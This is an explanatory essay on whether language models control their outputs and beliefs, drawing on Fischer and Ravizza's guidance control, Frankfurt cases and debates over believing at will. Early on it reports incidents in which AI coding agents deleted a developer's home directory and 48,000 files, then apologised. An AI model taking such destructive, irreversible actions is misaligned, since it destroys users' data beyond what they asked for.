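# Whether AI systems control their outputs and stated beliefs in the way agents do

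## What control over an action is, and how a language model produces an answer

Philosophers of action study what it takes for a person to control something they do, rather than have it happen to them like a sneeze. Language models now work as assistants that write code, send messages and change files, and some philosophers and AI researchers have begun to ask the same question about learned systems, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. They have not agreed on an answer. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026), a survey in the journal *Philosophy Compass*, lists attitudes (such as belief), reasoning and agency among the disputed topics, and traces the disputes to much older disagreements about the nature of language and cognition.

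Suppose a user asks an assistant model with access to the files on their computer to delete a folder. The model outputs "This folder is safe to delete" and then deletes the folder, which held the only copy of something the user needed. What would it mean for the model to control either the statement or the deletion?

Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* reports that a model from the company Anthropic mistook a developer's home directory for a temporary backup, deleted it and responded "Sorry, typo". Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, describes an agent running in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, that deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds and then apologised. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes those deletions to junctions, which are entries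 that look like ordinary folders but lead somewhere else on the disk. The apologies don't show whether the models controlled their actions, because the process that produced the deletions also produced the apologies.

### Doing, saying and believing

A reason is a consideration that counts for or against something. Practical reasons count for or against doing something. The user's request and a full disk are practical reasons to delete the folder, and the loss of a thesis is a practical reason not to. Epistemic reasons count for or against the truth of a claim. A backup log with today's date is an epistemic reason to think the folder is safe to delete. One fact can be a reason of both kinds, as when a failed backup is evidence that the folder isn't safe to delete and also counts against deleting it. An incentive can be a practical reason without being an epistemic one. If a developer rewards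 a model each time it tells a user that a folder is safe to delete, the reward is a practical reason for the model to say so but is not evidence that the folder is safe to delete.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) also distinguishes normative reasons, which favour an action, from motivating reasons, for which someone acts. The failed backup is a normative reason against the deletion whether or not anything in the model registers it. It is much harder to establish whether a model ever does anything *for* a reason. A sensible output is not enough to show this, because it can come about in many ways.

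Deleting a folder is clearly an action, at least when a person does it. Saying that the folder is safe is also an action. People say such things to inform, to please, or to finish a job, so practical reasons apply to the statement as much as to the deletion. Believing that the folder is safe is different from saying so. In a model, a belief would be a state that represents how things are and shapes the model's answers and choices, and the model's statements may not match it. Even in people, control over belief seems to differ from control over action. Rettler (2017), in *In defense of doxastic blame*, points out that someone can turn on the television at will but cannot believe at will that it is already on. An account of control that suits the deletion, and perhaps the statement, may therefore not suit the belief.

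### How the model gets from request to deletion

A language model produces its answer one small piece at a time.

1. The model itself is a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training fixes them, and in ordinary use they stay the same while the model answers.
2. Software assembles a text for the model to work on, called the context. The user's request is only one part of it. *How to Count AIs* (2026), an article on liability for AI agents, lists the rest: a long "system" prompt from the provider, a set of memories, and instructions for using tools. The software cuts all this into tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
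3. From the weights and the context, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary: how likely that token is to come next. After "This folder is", it might give "safe" 80%, "not" 8% and "empty" 5%, and spread the remaining 7% over thousands of others.
4. A program draws one token at random in line with those probabilities. (A setting called temperature makes the draw more or less even.)
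5. The program adds the token to the context and the model computes again, until a drawn token marks the end of the answer.
6. Some outputs have a special form that the surrounding software treats as a command, known as a tool call. If the output names a delete tool and a folder, the software deletes the folder, adds the result to the context, and lets the model continue.

An AI agent, in the engineer's sense, is this loop run many times over, with planning, searching and correcting along the way.

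At this level of description, the statement and the deletion are the same kind of event, because each begins as a string of tokens. A user reads the statement, and a program executes the delete command. If the model writes "This folder is safe to delete" first, that sentence is in the context when the model computes the command, so it can be one of the causes of the deletion.

The weights come from two stages of training. In pretraining, developers train the model to predict the next token across a very large body of text. According to *How to Count AIs*, a model has no particular goal after pretraining, except perhaps predicting the next token. In post-training, developers turn the model into an assistant by training it on examples of good answers and rewarding answers that people or other models rate highly. They hope the model learns the values they had in mind when they chose the examples,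 but they can't guarantee that it will. Training also produces a persona, the character (usually "the assistant") in whose voice the model answers. The same weights can produce other voices in a different context, so "the model controlled the deletion" and "the assistant controlled the deletion" may be different claims.

Describing these steps doesn't settle whether a language model controls its answer, any more than describing neurons firing would settle whether a person controls an action. But the steps show what an experimenter can hold fixed or change, and on the leading philosophical account, control depends on what happens when some things are held fixed and others are changed.

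### Guiding the car without being able to turn it

The account comes from *Responsibility and Control*, a 1998 book by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. It distinguishes two kinds of control, which Fischer (2010) illustrates in *Precis of My Way* with a driver who wants to turn right, turns the wheel, and guides the car to the right. The car works properly, so the driver could have gone left. Fischer calls the actual guiding "guidance control", and the power to guide the car some other way "regulative control".

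In another version of the case, the car has a hidden fault. If the driver tried to steer anywhere but right, the car would still go right, exactly as it actually does. The driver never tries, so the fault has no effect and the driver steers just as before. This driver has guidance control without regulative control. The car could not have gone left, but the driver still steered it, unlike a driver whose arm jerks the wheel in a seizure.

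The driver of the faulty car could arguably still have *tried* to turn left. Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, had already described a case in which the agent could not even have decided otherwise. He was arguing against the principle that people are morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise. A man called Black wants Jones to perform a certain action but would rather not intervene unnecessarily, so he waits to see what Jones is about to decide. If Jones were going to decide against the action, Black would step in with a threat, a potion, hypnosis, or direct manipulation of Jones's brain. Black can tell in advance because, say, Jones's face has always twitched before one decision and never before the other. Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, so Black does nothing. Jones could not have done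 otherwise, yet Frankfurt thinks it would be quite unreasonable to excuse him, since Black's readiness to interfere played no part in leading him to act. Philosophers now call examples of this form Frankfurt cases.

Critics reply that Jones still has an alternative of a kind, because his face might have twitched the other way. Fischer calls such possibilities "flickers of freedom" and argues that an involuntary twitch is too flimsy to make someone responsible who otherwise would not be. Fischer (2006), in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, quotes William Rowe and R. Jay Wallace, who both suspect him of simply declaring which alternatives count, and he concedes that he has plausible considerations but no decisive argument. He also notes that there are other ways to reach the same conclusion, so the account does not depend on Frankfurt's example.

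To turn the folder example into a Frankfurt case, suppose the software around the model has a hidden rule that replaces any output that begins to look like a refusal with the delete command. The model outputs the delete command itself, so the rule never takes effect. The folder would have been deleted whatever the model did, but that alone does not show that the model failed to guide the deletion, just as Black's presence does not show that Jones did not act on his own.

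The example also shows why Fischer and Ravizza test the mechanism that produced the act and not simply the agent. Jones would not have acted differently if he had been given a good reason to, because Black would have stopped him. That makes Jones look unresponsive to reasons, although he isn't. Fischer and Ravizza therefore hold fixed the process that actually led to the act and ask how it would respond if the reasons were different. They leave out Black's intervention because it is a different process. By "mechanism" Fischer means little more than "way", here the ordinary way Jones thinks about what to do. In the folder case, the hidden rule is not part of the way the deletion came about.

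Fischer defends the account partly because he does not want our standing as agents to "hang on a thread", so that a discovery in physics could remove it. Whether the laws of nature give probabilities of 100% or 99% should make no difference. The same reasoning applies to step 4 above, so it should not matter much to guidance control whether a program always takes the most probable token or draws one at random.

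Guidance control also requires ownership, which means that the mechanism must be the agent's own. It becomes the agent's own when the agent comes to see itself, based on appropriate evidence, as the source of its behaviour and as a fair target for attitudes such as gratitude and resentment.

Fischer had human beings in mind, and mentions robots as an example of what we would rather not be, but others have applied his account to machines. *The Specification Trap* (2025) applies guidance control to AI systems and treats it as a matter of functional organisation that does not require subjective experience. It also raises the doubt that if a system's responsiveness consists entirely of optimisation against a fixed reward, the system has "the functional description of reasons-responsiveness without the constitutive process." This objection concerns the origin of the responsiveness, which the test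 of responsiveness does not cover. A defender of AI control could fairly answer that, in Fischer and Ravizza's account, history is part of the requirement of ownership.

### How responsive is responsive enough?

Responsiveness to reasons consists of receptivity, the capacity to recognise reasons, and reactivity, the capacity to act on the reasons one recognises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* illustrates the difference with Matilda, who is greatly enjoying a waltz when she is told that her mother has been badly hurt and needs her. Matilda is receptive to this reason, because she admits that she ought to stop, but she does not react to it and keeps waltzing.

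Fischer and Ravizza considered three standards. Let $V$ be the set of possible cases in which there is sufficient reason to do otherwise and the same kind of mechanism operates. Let $R$ be the cases in $V$ where the agent recognises the reason, and $A$ the cases in $R$ where the agent then does otherwise for that reason. Roughly:

- Strong responsiveness requires $A = R = V$. The agent recognises every sufficient reason and acts on it.
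- Weak responsiveness requires only that $A$ is not empty. One case is enough.
- Moderate responsiveness requires that $A$ is not empty and also that $R$ forms an understandable pattern, with some moral reasons in it.

The strong standard is too strict because anyone who knowingly does wrong fails to meet it and would therefore escape responsibility. The weak standard is too lenient because it counts people as responsible even when their sensitivity to reasons is tiny or insane. Fischer and Ravizza (2012) therefore settle on the moderate standard, which is stricter about recognising reasons than about reacting to them, in *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, a chapter first printed in the 1998 book.

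Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, give an example of a pattern that is hard to understand. Someone buys a concert ticket for $50. The buyer would have recognised a price of $5 million as a sufficient reason not to buy, but would have seen no such reason at $6 million. Unless something explains this, the buyer's way of deciding looks too strange to count as control. Adding more cases doesn't help if they are odd in the same way. The philosopher Michael McKenna imagines a woman for whom the only reasons not to help a man are that he wears a Yankees hat, has just sung a Beatles song, or smells of garlic. To test whether a pattern is understandable, Fischer and Ravizza imagine a sane and reasonable outsider who interviews the agent about a range of cases and sees whether the answers make sense together.

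The lenient standard for reacting depends on the claim that reactivity is "all of a piece", meaning that a mechanism that can react to one reason to do otherwise can react to all of them. Many of their readers reject this claim. If it is right, one success proves that the mechanism has the general capacity, and every failure is a failure to use it. This fits a familiar view of weak-willed people, on which they know what they should do and could do it, but don't. It is less clear whether the claim fits anything else, and Fischer has since said that he could give it up and keep the main parts of his theory.

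The choice of standard matters for current arguments about AI. In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) argues that weak responsiveness is sufficient for both human and artificial agents, and that language models arguably show some responsiveness already. She cites Fischer and Ravizza's 1998 book for the definition, but they offered it as a first approximation and rejected it one chapter later. Someone can still defend the weak standard, but not by appealing to their authority.

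### Ten folders

A numerical example makes the definitions easier to judge. It has ten variants of the folder case, each with a sufficient reason not to delete the folder. In one, last night's backup failed. In another, the user wrote an hour earlier that the folder must stay. In three others, a program is still writing to the folder, the folder has a second owner, or the user has plainly mistyped its name. In four more, the folder contains a legal notice, patient records that a clinic needs tomorrow, the only copy of a thesis, or the keys to an encrypted disk. In the tenth, a junction inside the folder leads to the user's home directory. The weights, the system prompt and the settings are the same in all ten.

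An experimenter needs an observable measure of whether the system recognises a reason. We can count the system as recognising one when its output, before any command, names the fact as counting against deletion. This measure is rough, because a model might name the fact in a sentence that doesn't influence the command, or the fact might influence the command without appearing in the text.

Suppose the system recognises the reason in nine of the ten variants, all but the junction, but holds back in only one. It fails the strong standard both because it misses one reason and because it doesn't act on eight that it recognises. It meets the weak standard, and also the moderate one, provided that an outsider could make sense of the nine reasons it recognises and that some of them, such as the patients' records, are moral reasons. The original deletion therefore counts as responsive in the way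 that guidance control requires, even though the system would have deleted the folder in nine of the ten variants.

Now suppose it recognises the same nine reasons but goes ahead with the deletion every time. It then fails all three standards, because its remarks about backups and legal notices have no effect on what it deletes.

Neither result distinguishes weak from moderate responsiveness. An example that does is a system that recognises the reason in only one variant and holds back in that variant.

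| Recognises the reason in | Holds back in | Strong | Weak | Moderate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 10 | passes | passes | passes |
| 9 of 10 | 1 | fails | passes | passes |
| 9 of 10 | 0 | fails | fails | fails |
| 1 of 10 | 1 | fails | passes | fails |

A system in the bottom row is responsive enough for Sekatskaya and not for Fischer and Ravizza.

If the system fails to hold back in all ten variants, that is weak evidence that it lacks the capacity, because the definitions concern possible cases and ten variants are only a sample of those. If the system would hold back in one tenth of all suitable variants, and an experimenter picked ten at random from a very large stock, the chance of seeing no restraint would be $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. A single success can also mislead, because the agent must do otherwise *for that reason*. A deletion that fails only because the file system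 has locked the folder doesn't count as a success. One refusal in ten is also weak evidence of the capacity if the same system refuses about one time in ten when nothing counts against deleting.

### The man who would leave only for a fire

The philosopher Alfred Mele has raised an objection that applies to the second row of the table. *Replies* (Fischer and Ravizza, 2000) quotes his example. Fred has such severe agoraphobia that he has not left his house in ten years, despite his family's efforts, and he misses his daughter's wedding. But he is even more afraid of raging fires than of leaving the house. If there had been a fire in his house that day, he would have gone out, and gone on to the wedding. So there is a possible case in which Fred recognises a sufficient reason to leave and acts on it. He therefore passes the test for reactivity, and the account counts him as responsible for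 staying at home. Mele thinks this is a mistake, because it would take something as frightening as a fire to make Fred leave.

In their reply, Fischer and Ravizza accept the result and try to make it seem less strange. They argue that being morally responsible is not the same as being blameworthy, and they would not blame Fred. They also distinguish him from a person whose urges are truly irresistible and from one whose brain someone else is manipulating. Fred's fear is strong, but he can act against it. They add that the drastic incentive he needs to do so might help explain why blame would be out of place.

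This distinction is reasonable, but it weakens the notion of control considerably. If Fred has control over staying at home, then "control" covers cases in which almost nothing anybody could say or offer would make a difference. By 2006, Fischer was no longer sure what to say about such cases. He wrote that he could accept a stricter condition with "spheres of responsiveness", in which reacting only to the most extreme reasons would not be enough, but he did not say where the borders of the spheres would lie. McKenna reports Mele's remark that it is very hard to specify how much weaker the requirement to react to reasons may be than the requirement to recognise them. *Moral Responsibility and Motivational Mechanisms* sides with Mele and argues that responsibility needs much stronger responsiveness than Fischer and Ravizza require.

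The verdict on the folder case changes under a stricter condition that requires the system to hold back in at least half of the cases in which it recognises the reason. It holds back in only one of nine, or 11%, so it fails. Counting cases may not be the best measure either. If the one variant that stops the system is the clinic's records, and it ignores everything less grave, the system looks a lot like Fred. If the variant that stops it is no weightier than those it ignores, the problem is different, since nobody could say why that reason works and the others don't.

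### A reason the agent cannot see

Fred has trouble acting on reasons, and Todd and Tognazzini found a matching problem with recognising them. Their character Tony slaps you in the face to amuse a friend. He can recognise that a slap would hurt Jessica, Brian or anyone else, and that this is a reason not to slap them, but inexplicably he cannot recognise *your* pain as a reason. His mechanism still passes the moderate standard, which doesn't require perfection, because it is receptive to reasons in a wide range of cases and reacts to them in at least one. Yet it seems wrong to hold him responsible for ignoring a reason he was unable to see.

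Fischer and Ravizza could answer that Tony's pattern is too odd to be understandable, but then Tony would not be responsible for slapping Jessica either, even though he sees her pain perfectly well. Todd and Tognazzini try three repairs. The first is to say that receptivity, too, is all of a piece, so that anyone who can recognise one reason can recognise any other, but it is hard to believe that nobody can have a blind spot. The second is to say that this holds only within each type of reason, so that whoever can see one person's pain as a reason can see anyone's pain as a reason. That is more plausible, but a person could still be blind to a whole type. The third is to require that the agent be able to recognise the reason that is actually present.

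This matters more for models than the strange example of Tony suggests. The system in the example recognises nine reasons but misses the junction. If the folder actually contains a junction, as apparently happened with the 48,000 files, the unrepaired account still implies that the deletion is responsive to reasons, because the system has a good record on backups and legal notices. Yet the system could not register the one fact that mattered. With the last repair, the same system can have control over deleting a folder whose backup failed but lack it over deleting a folder with a junction inside. That seems the better result, but it means that no number of tests on other folders can settle whether the system has control over deleting this one.

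The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits McKenna and Paul Russell with a related worry about reactivity. If determinism is true, an agent who ignored a reason would ignore it again in the nearest case with that same reason. The evidence that the agent could have reacted comes entirely from cases involving other reasons. For example, a model run again with the same weights, context and sequence of draws will output the same delete command every time.

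### Which mechanism is "the same"?

Every version of the test depends on what the same mechanism would do in other cases, so it needs a criterion for what counts as the same mechanism. Fischer and Ravizza rely on examples and intuition instead, and one of their examples is open to dispute. Brown is addicted to a drug called Plezu, and he resists it only when a strong reason gives him far more energy or focus than usual. Fischer and Ravizza conclude that a different mechanism is then at work, and that Brown's ordinary mechanism remains unreactive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, McKenna objected that Brown could more simply have one mechanism that reacts only to strong reasons. Fischer and Ravizza cannot accept that reading without giving up their claim that a mechanism able to react to one reason to act differently can react to any such reason. They could have treated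 Fred the same way as Brown, by saying that the fire switches him to a new mechanism and that his ordinary one fails the test. Instead they said that his mechanism could respond even to the wedding.

Ishtiyaque Haji, who defends a similar theory, tries to say more precisely what a mechanism is. He holds fixed the desire that leads to the action, whatever gives that desire its strength, and the agent's scheme of values. The base of an addict's desire for the drug is so strong that only something like the fear of immediate death can overcome the desire, so it fails the test without any appeal to a second mechanism. Carl Ginet proposes to drop mechanisms and ask whether the agent, as he actually was at the time, was responsive to reasons. Fischer likes the idea but suspects that the difficulty will return, because one must then say what belongs to "the agent as he actually was".

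The candidates for the mechanism are unusually explicit in a language model. Researchers can keep the weights, system prompt and settings fixed, change one line about the backup, and run the model again, which nobody can do with a person. But they still have to choose what counts as the mechanism, and the verdict can depend on that choice. Suppose the system that recognises nine reasons and holds back in one variant wrote two pages of reasoning in that variant, but issued the command after a sentence or two in the others. If the mechanism is the weights, the same mechanism operated in all ten variants and the system held back in one, so it passes. If the mechanism is the weights answering briefly, the two pages of reasoning belong to a different mechanism, just as Brown's extra focus did. The mechanism behind the original deletion then operated only in the other nine variants, and the system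 held back in none of them, so it fails on the same ten outputs. Haji's proposal would settle the choice only if the model had a desire and a scheme of values to hold fixed, and whether it has either is part of the dispute.

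## Whether people control what they believe

Suppose a person, not a model, deletes the folder. Nadia, who looks after an office's computers, opens the backup log, sees today's date, comes to believe that the backup worked, and presses delete. She decided to delete the folder, and she could have put it off until Tuesday. It is much less clear that she decided to believe the backup had worked, since she simply had that belief after reading the log.

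Doxastic voluntarism is the view that people can believe something by deciding to, and doxastic involuntarism is its denial. Descartes treated assent as an act of the will, while Hobbes objected that people believe a valid proof or a credible report whether they want to or not. John Locke argued that rulers should not punish people for their religion, because nobody can believe on command. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Voluntarism* (2024), most contemporary authors reject direct control over belief. Many of them still think that people control their beliefs in some other way, because people criticise each other for foolish beliefs but not for headaches.

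People can also act on a claim without believing it. Nadia might delete the folder because her manager insists that the backup worked, even though she doubts it did. Philosophers call this accepting the claim. Hardly anyone doubts that people can accept claims at will, so the dispute is only about belief. Some apparent examples of deciding to believe may be acceptance instead.

### Half a billion dollars for a belief

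The best-known case against voluntarism comes from a 1988 article by the American philosopher William Alston. He wanted to refute the idea that a justified belief is one that violates no intellectual duty. Odoj (2025), in *Doxastic Responsibility and the Challenge of Doxastic Voluntarism*, sets out his reasoning in roughly this form:

1. People have a duty to do something only if they are able to do it.
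2. People are not free to choose what they believe.
3. So people have no duties about what to believe.

To support step 2, Alston asks his readers to try to believe, just by deciding to, that the United States is still a colony of Great Britain. If they can't imagine wanting to believe this, they can suppose that someone offers them $500 million to do so. Alston is sure that he couldn't do it even then, and he very much doubts that any human being could.

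The offer tests only the most direct kind of control. Alston distinguishes four kinds:

- Basic control is the kind people have over raising an arm or picturing a pink elephant. They just do it.
- Non-basic immediate control is the kind people have over opening a door. It takes a single act, but the hinges have to work.
- Long-range control is the kind people have over their weight. It takes many acts over weeks or months, with other business in between.
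- Indirect influence covers everything that affects what people come to believe without reliably producing one particular belief, such as reading more widely.

*Doxastic Voluntarism, Pt. 2* (2011), a handout for a philosophy course, explains why Alston thinks the weaker kinds don't help. Nadia can look for more evidence right away, but that gives her control over whether she has a view about the backup, not over which view it is. To control which view she forms, she would have to search with the aim of reaching a particular belief, and Alston thinks people almost never do this. Over months, someone could read only one side, spend time with believers or try hypnosis, but these methods very rarely produce the intended belief. Alston grants that people influence their beliefs, but he thinks this influence is too unreliable to count as control.

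According to the handout, the argument has a gap. Alston claims that people can't control their belief in obvious truths, because that would require being able to believe obvious falsehoods. But Nadia could stop believing that the backup worked and become undecided, rather than believe that it failed. Step 1 also has a problem. If duties require voluntary control, it is hard to see why reasons don't. Yet if people had a reason to believe something only when they could believe it at will, nobody would ever have a reason to believe anything, and the date on the log plainly gives Nadia one. So "able to" in step 1 probably shouldn't mean "able to at will".

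The philosopher Richard Feldman points out that people can control their belief that their office lights are off by turning them off. Similarly, if somebody offered Nadia $1,000 to believe that the folder has a current backup, she could run a backup. She would control her belief only indirectly, by changing what is on the disk, and the belief would then follow the evidence as usual. This method works only for beliefs about facts that the believer can change.

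Alston relies on introspection, and some researchers have looked for better evidence. John Turri, David Rose and Wesley Buckwalter found that most people who read their short stories agreed that the characters could choose what to believe. Nottelmann, Booth and Lomholt then found that people also describe a belief as chosen when the character obviously acquired it indirectly, so the earlier result doesn't support direct control. Corey Cusimano and Geoffrey Goodwin found that people think others have more voluntary control over their beliefs than they have over their own. These studies measure what people think about belief, not what they can do. Cusimano and Goodwin's result fits Alston's view a little better than his opponents', as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests, because people know more about their own evidence and reasoning than about anyone else's.

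### Could any believer do it?

Alston claims only that human beings can't believe at will. Bernard Williams argued in "Deciding to Believe", an essay in his 1973 book *Problems of the Self*, that we can't even conceive of creatures who believe at will, because beliefs aim at truth. On his view, believing differs from blushing, which people can't do at will but we can easily imagine other creatures doing. If Alston is right and Williams is wrong, a different kind of believer might be able to believe at will, as Winnie Ma and Vincent Valton have suggested about AI.

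An earlier handout from the same course, *Doxastic Voluntarism, Pt. 1* (2011), finds two arguments in one dense paragraph of Williams's essay. One is about the moment before. If someone set out to acquire a "belief" whether or not it was true, and was fully aware of doing so, they could hardly think of the result as a belief, which is "something purporting to represent reality". The other argument is about what happens afterwards, and runs roughly as follows:

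1. Anyone who can believe at will must be able to know that they can.
2. To know this, they must be able to know, of some belief they still hold, that they acquired it at will.
3. Whoever acquires a belief at will acquires it regardless of whether it is true.
4. Nobody can know that they hold a belief and that they acquired it, and still hold it, regardless of whether it is true.
5. So nobody can believe at will.

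Step 4 is central to the argument. If Nadia thought at noon, "I believe the backup worked, and only because I decided to believe it this morning", she would no longer believe it by the time she finished the thought.

The other steps are weaker. *Controlling Attitudes* (Hieronymi 2004) discusses a counterexample by Jonathan Bennett about an invented community called the Credamites. A Credamite sometimes wills himself to believe something for which he already has some evidence, and he immediately forgets that he did so. If someone later tells him, he either rejects the news or loses the belief. Every Credamite knows that he sometimes believes at will, but he never knows it about a belief he still has, so step 2 fails. The handout gives an everyday parallel: people know that they forget things, but nobody can name a fact that they have forgotten and still forget. Forgetting isn't something people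 do on purpose, though, and perhaps people can know what they are able to do only by knowing what they are doing on particular occasions. Step 3 fails for anyone who can choose a belief only when the evidence is evenly balanced, because that person isn't ignoring the truth altogether.

Hieronymi thinks Williams was right, but for a different reason. She argues that a consideration can count in favour of a belief by bearing on whether the belief is true or on whether it would be good to have. The butler's desire for revenge bears on whether he is guilty. Hieronymi calls it a constitutive reason for believing him guilty, because anyone who finds such reasons convincing already believes that he did it. If believing him guilty were the only way to save your life, that would be what she calls an extrinsic reason. If you found it convincing, you would come to believe only that it would be good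 to believe him guilty, which is a different belief.

Hieronymi argues that believing can't be an ordinary action. People often act for practical reasons, but practical reasons for having a belief are extrinsic, and having any number of them never amounts to believing. Kieran Setiya objected that her argument proves too much, since it implies that nobody can voluntarily *intend* to form a belief either. Hieronymi accepted that implication as correct.

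She still thinks people have agency over their beliefs, and she describes two kinds, evaluative control and managerial control. Nadia exercises evaluative control when she settles the question of whether the backup worked, because settling the question is the same thing as believing the answer. She exercises managerial control when she acts on her own mind as she might act on any other object, for example by running a backup so that she will believe there is one. Managerial control is voluntary, but it isn't limited to one's own beliefs, since Nadia could change her manager's belief in the same way. Only the believer has evaluative control over a belief, and it doesn't include a choice of answers.

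The number of steps it takes to produce a belief doesn't determine whether someone believes at will. Cooking dinner takes many steps and is still voluntary. Clumsiness is therefore not the reason a clumsy method of producing a belief falls short of believing at will, and a quicker method would be no closer to it. This suggests that the Credamites don't believe at will but manage their minds very fast.

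### A million dollars for an intention

Most people would say that they control their intentions if they control anything. Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, from 1983, suggests that intentions respond to rewards no better than beliefs do. A billionaire offers you $1 million if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm. You don't have to drink it to get the money, which would be paid hours earlier. But you know that by tomorrow afternoon you will have no reason to drink the toxin and a good reason not to, so it is hard to see how you could intend tonight to drink it.

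The million dollars is a reason to intend to drink, but not a reason to drink. Similarly, Alston's $500 million is a reason to have the belief that the United States is a colony, but not evidence for it. If the billionaire paid you for drinking, the intention would come easily, just as the belief would come if someone showed you good enough evidence.

The philosopher Conor McHugh, in *Attitudinal Control*, uses the puzzle to answer Alston. He agrees that people have no voluntary control over belief, by which he means control through decisions and intentions. Someone offered a reward for believing that it rained on Aristotle's thirtieth birthday would surely fail, however hard they tried. Nor can people put off believing something for five minutes, or believe it only on Tuesdays. But the same is true of intentions. People don't form a particular intention by first intending to form it, and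 they can't hold one only on Tuesdays. Yet someone who intends to betray a friend deserves blame for the intention, even if they never act on it. And if people weren't responsible for their intentions, it is hard to see how they could be responsible for acting on them.

McHugh concludes that responsibility requires some kind of control, but not voluntary control. People have what he calls "attitudinal control" over their beliefs and intentions, and they exercise it when they revise an attitude directly for reasons.

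The parallel between intention and belief is good but not perfect, because what people intend depends heavily on what they want, and what they believe isn't supposed to. It would be very odd to change your mind about the backup just because you feel like it, as you might change your plans for the evening. McHugh gives good grounds for thinking that an attitude can be under control without being under the control of the will, but he doesn't show that people have as much freedom in what they believe as in what they intend.

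### Beliefs that follow the evidence

McHugh's account of control over belief adapts Fischer and Ravizza's account of control over action. People are responsible for a belief only if it comes from a mechanism that is their own, such as perception, memory or reasoning, and that is receptive and reactive to epistemic reasons. In Nadia's case, the test is whether she would have noticed if the log had shown last month's date, and whether she would then have stopped believing that there was a current backup.

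This account handles some difficult cases well. People with paranoid delusions keep their delusions whatever evidence they are shown, often by reading evidence against a delusion as evidence for it. McHugh treats this as a failure to recognise reasons. Other people sincerely reject a prejudice but still seem to hold it. They recognise the reasons but fail to react to them, like someone who can't stop washing their hands. A wishful thinker, by contrast, can be responsible for a belief, as long as they would give it up in some cases.

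It is less obvious what makes a way of forming beliefs someone's own. McHugh mentions that a neural implant would not count if it took over a person's behaviour without their knowledge, and otherwise refers to the philosopher Miriam McCormick. She argued in 2011 that people can have guidance control over their beliefs, as well as their actions, by taking responsibility for how they form those beliefs.

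Matthias Steup and Sharon Ryan go further than McHugh and argue that beliefs are free in the same sense as actions, a view called doxastic compatibilism. Compatibilists about action hold that an action can be free even if earlier causes made it inevitable, as long as it meets other conditions, such as coming from a process that responds to reasons. Steup asks why responding to practical reasons should make an action free if responding to epistemic reasons doesn't make a belief free, and he calls this preference for practical reasons "chauvinism". He argues that anyone who accepts compatibilism about action should extend it to belief, but he generally doesn't argue for compatibilism about action itself.

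Steup (2017), in *Believing intentionally*, also argues that the will helps produce beliefs. In his examples, people have reasons for and against a claim, deliberate about which attitude to take, and then take that attitude because they have decided to. A juror weighing evidence of guilt might be one example. It is unclear what the decision adds, though, since Hieronymi would say that a juror who finds the evidence convincing already believes the defendant is guilty. Critics also point out, as Odoj reports, that most beliefs don't come from deliberation. People who see a tree, for example, just believe that it is there. Steup compares such beliefs to automatic but intentional actions such as brushing one's teeth. But people can choose to stop brushing partway through, while they can't choose to stop believing in a tree they see in front of them.

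Ryan answers Alston's cash offer with a story about driving. She sees a mother and child walking along the road, asks herself whether she should run them over, and immediately and freely decides not to. She couldn't do it for a million dollars, yet nobody would infer that she isn't free. So people may have control over their beliefs even if they can't form one for money. This is a good reply to the offer as Alston states it, but if Ryan did take the money and try, she would hit them, whereas someone who takes Alston's money and tries to believe will fail.

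Odoj argues more generally that people can act against even the strongest reasons, if only irrationally, but can't consciously adopt a belief against the reasons they see. Compatibilists may reply that Frankfurt's Jones was responsible even though he had no alternative. But Black took away Jones's alternatives without playing any part in what Jones did, whereas evidence both produces the belief and takes away the alternative. Frankfurt's example therefore doesn't settle the matter, and compatibilists also need to claim that control consists in being moved by good reasons. James Montmarquet defends something like this when he says that the influence of reason doesn't make an action involuntary and shouldn't make a belief unfree.

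### Thermometers, dogs and children

If responding to evidence were enough for control over a belief, a thermometer might seem to have that control, because its reading changes with the temperature.

The philosopher Rik Peels raises a similar worry. He imagines creatures who form roughly the beliefs that people would form in their place, but who can do nothing to influence those beliefs. They can't gather evidence, work on their intellectual virtues or improve how they think. Peels expects his readers to agree that these creatures aren't responsible for what they believe. If he is right, responding to evidence isn't enough for responsibility, which depends on control over the things that influence a belief, such as, in Nadia's case, whether she opened the log.

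Kalis and Schaubroeck (2018), in *Control over Our Beliefs?*, reply that Peels's creatures don't really respond to reasons but only register inputs, as a thermostat does, whereas reflective people think of their beliefs as responses to reasons. This reply protects compatibilism, but it sets a higher standard than McHugh's test, which is about how a belief would vary with the evidence. Peels's creatures seem to pass that test.

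Kalis and Schaubroeck also object to Peels's own view. In their example, a prime minister doesn't know about a fraud, but would have come across proof of it by accident if they had ordered orange juice instead of coffee that morning. The prime minister controlled the choice of drink, and a different choice would have changed the belief, but it doesn't follow that the prime minister should have known. Peels can answer that his account is about intellectual duties, and nobody has an intellectual duty to order juice. But then he has to say which actions people have a duty to take, and the natural answer is those that can be expected to bring in relevant evidence. That brings him closer to the view he is criticising. Holocaust deniers are also a hard case for him because, as Kalis and Schaubroeck say, people blame them mainly for not accepting the evidence others show them, not for failing to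 look for it.

Rettler compares people with thermometers on a finer scale. A plant that bends towards sunlight and litmus paper that turns red in acid merely react to stimuli. Many animals and small children are also sensitive to reasons, which means that they can combine new information with what they already have and learn from experience. Adults can also appreciate reasons, which means that they can recognise them as reasons and change their minds accordingly. On this scale a thermometer belongs with the litmus paper. If three other thermometers show a different temperature, its reading won't change, whereas a child who noticed the difference might begin to doubt it. So the thermometer isn't a counterexample to the claim that sensitivity to *reasons* gives control.

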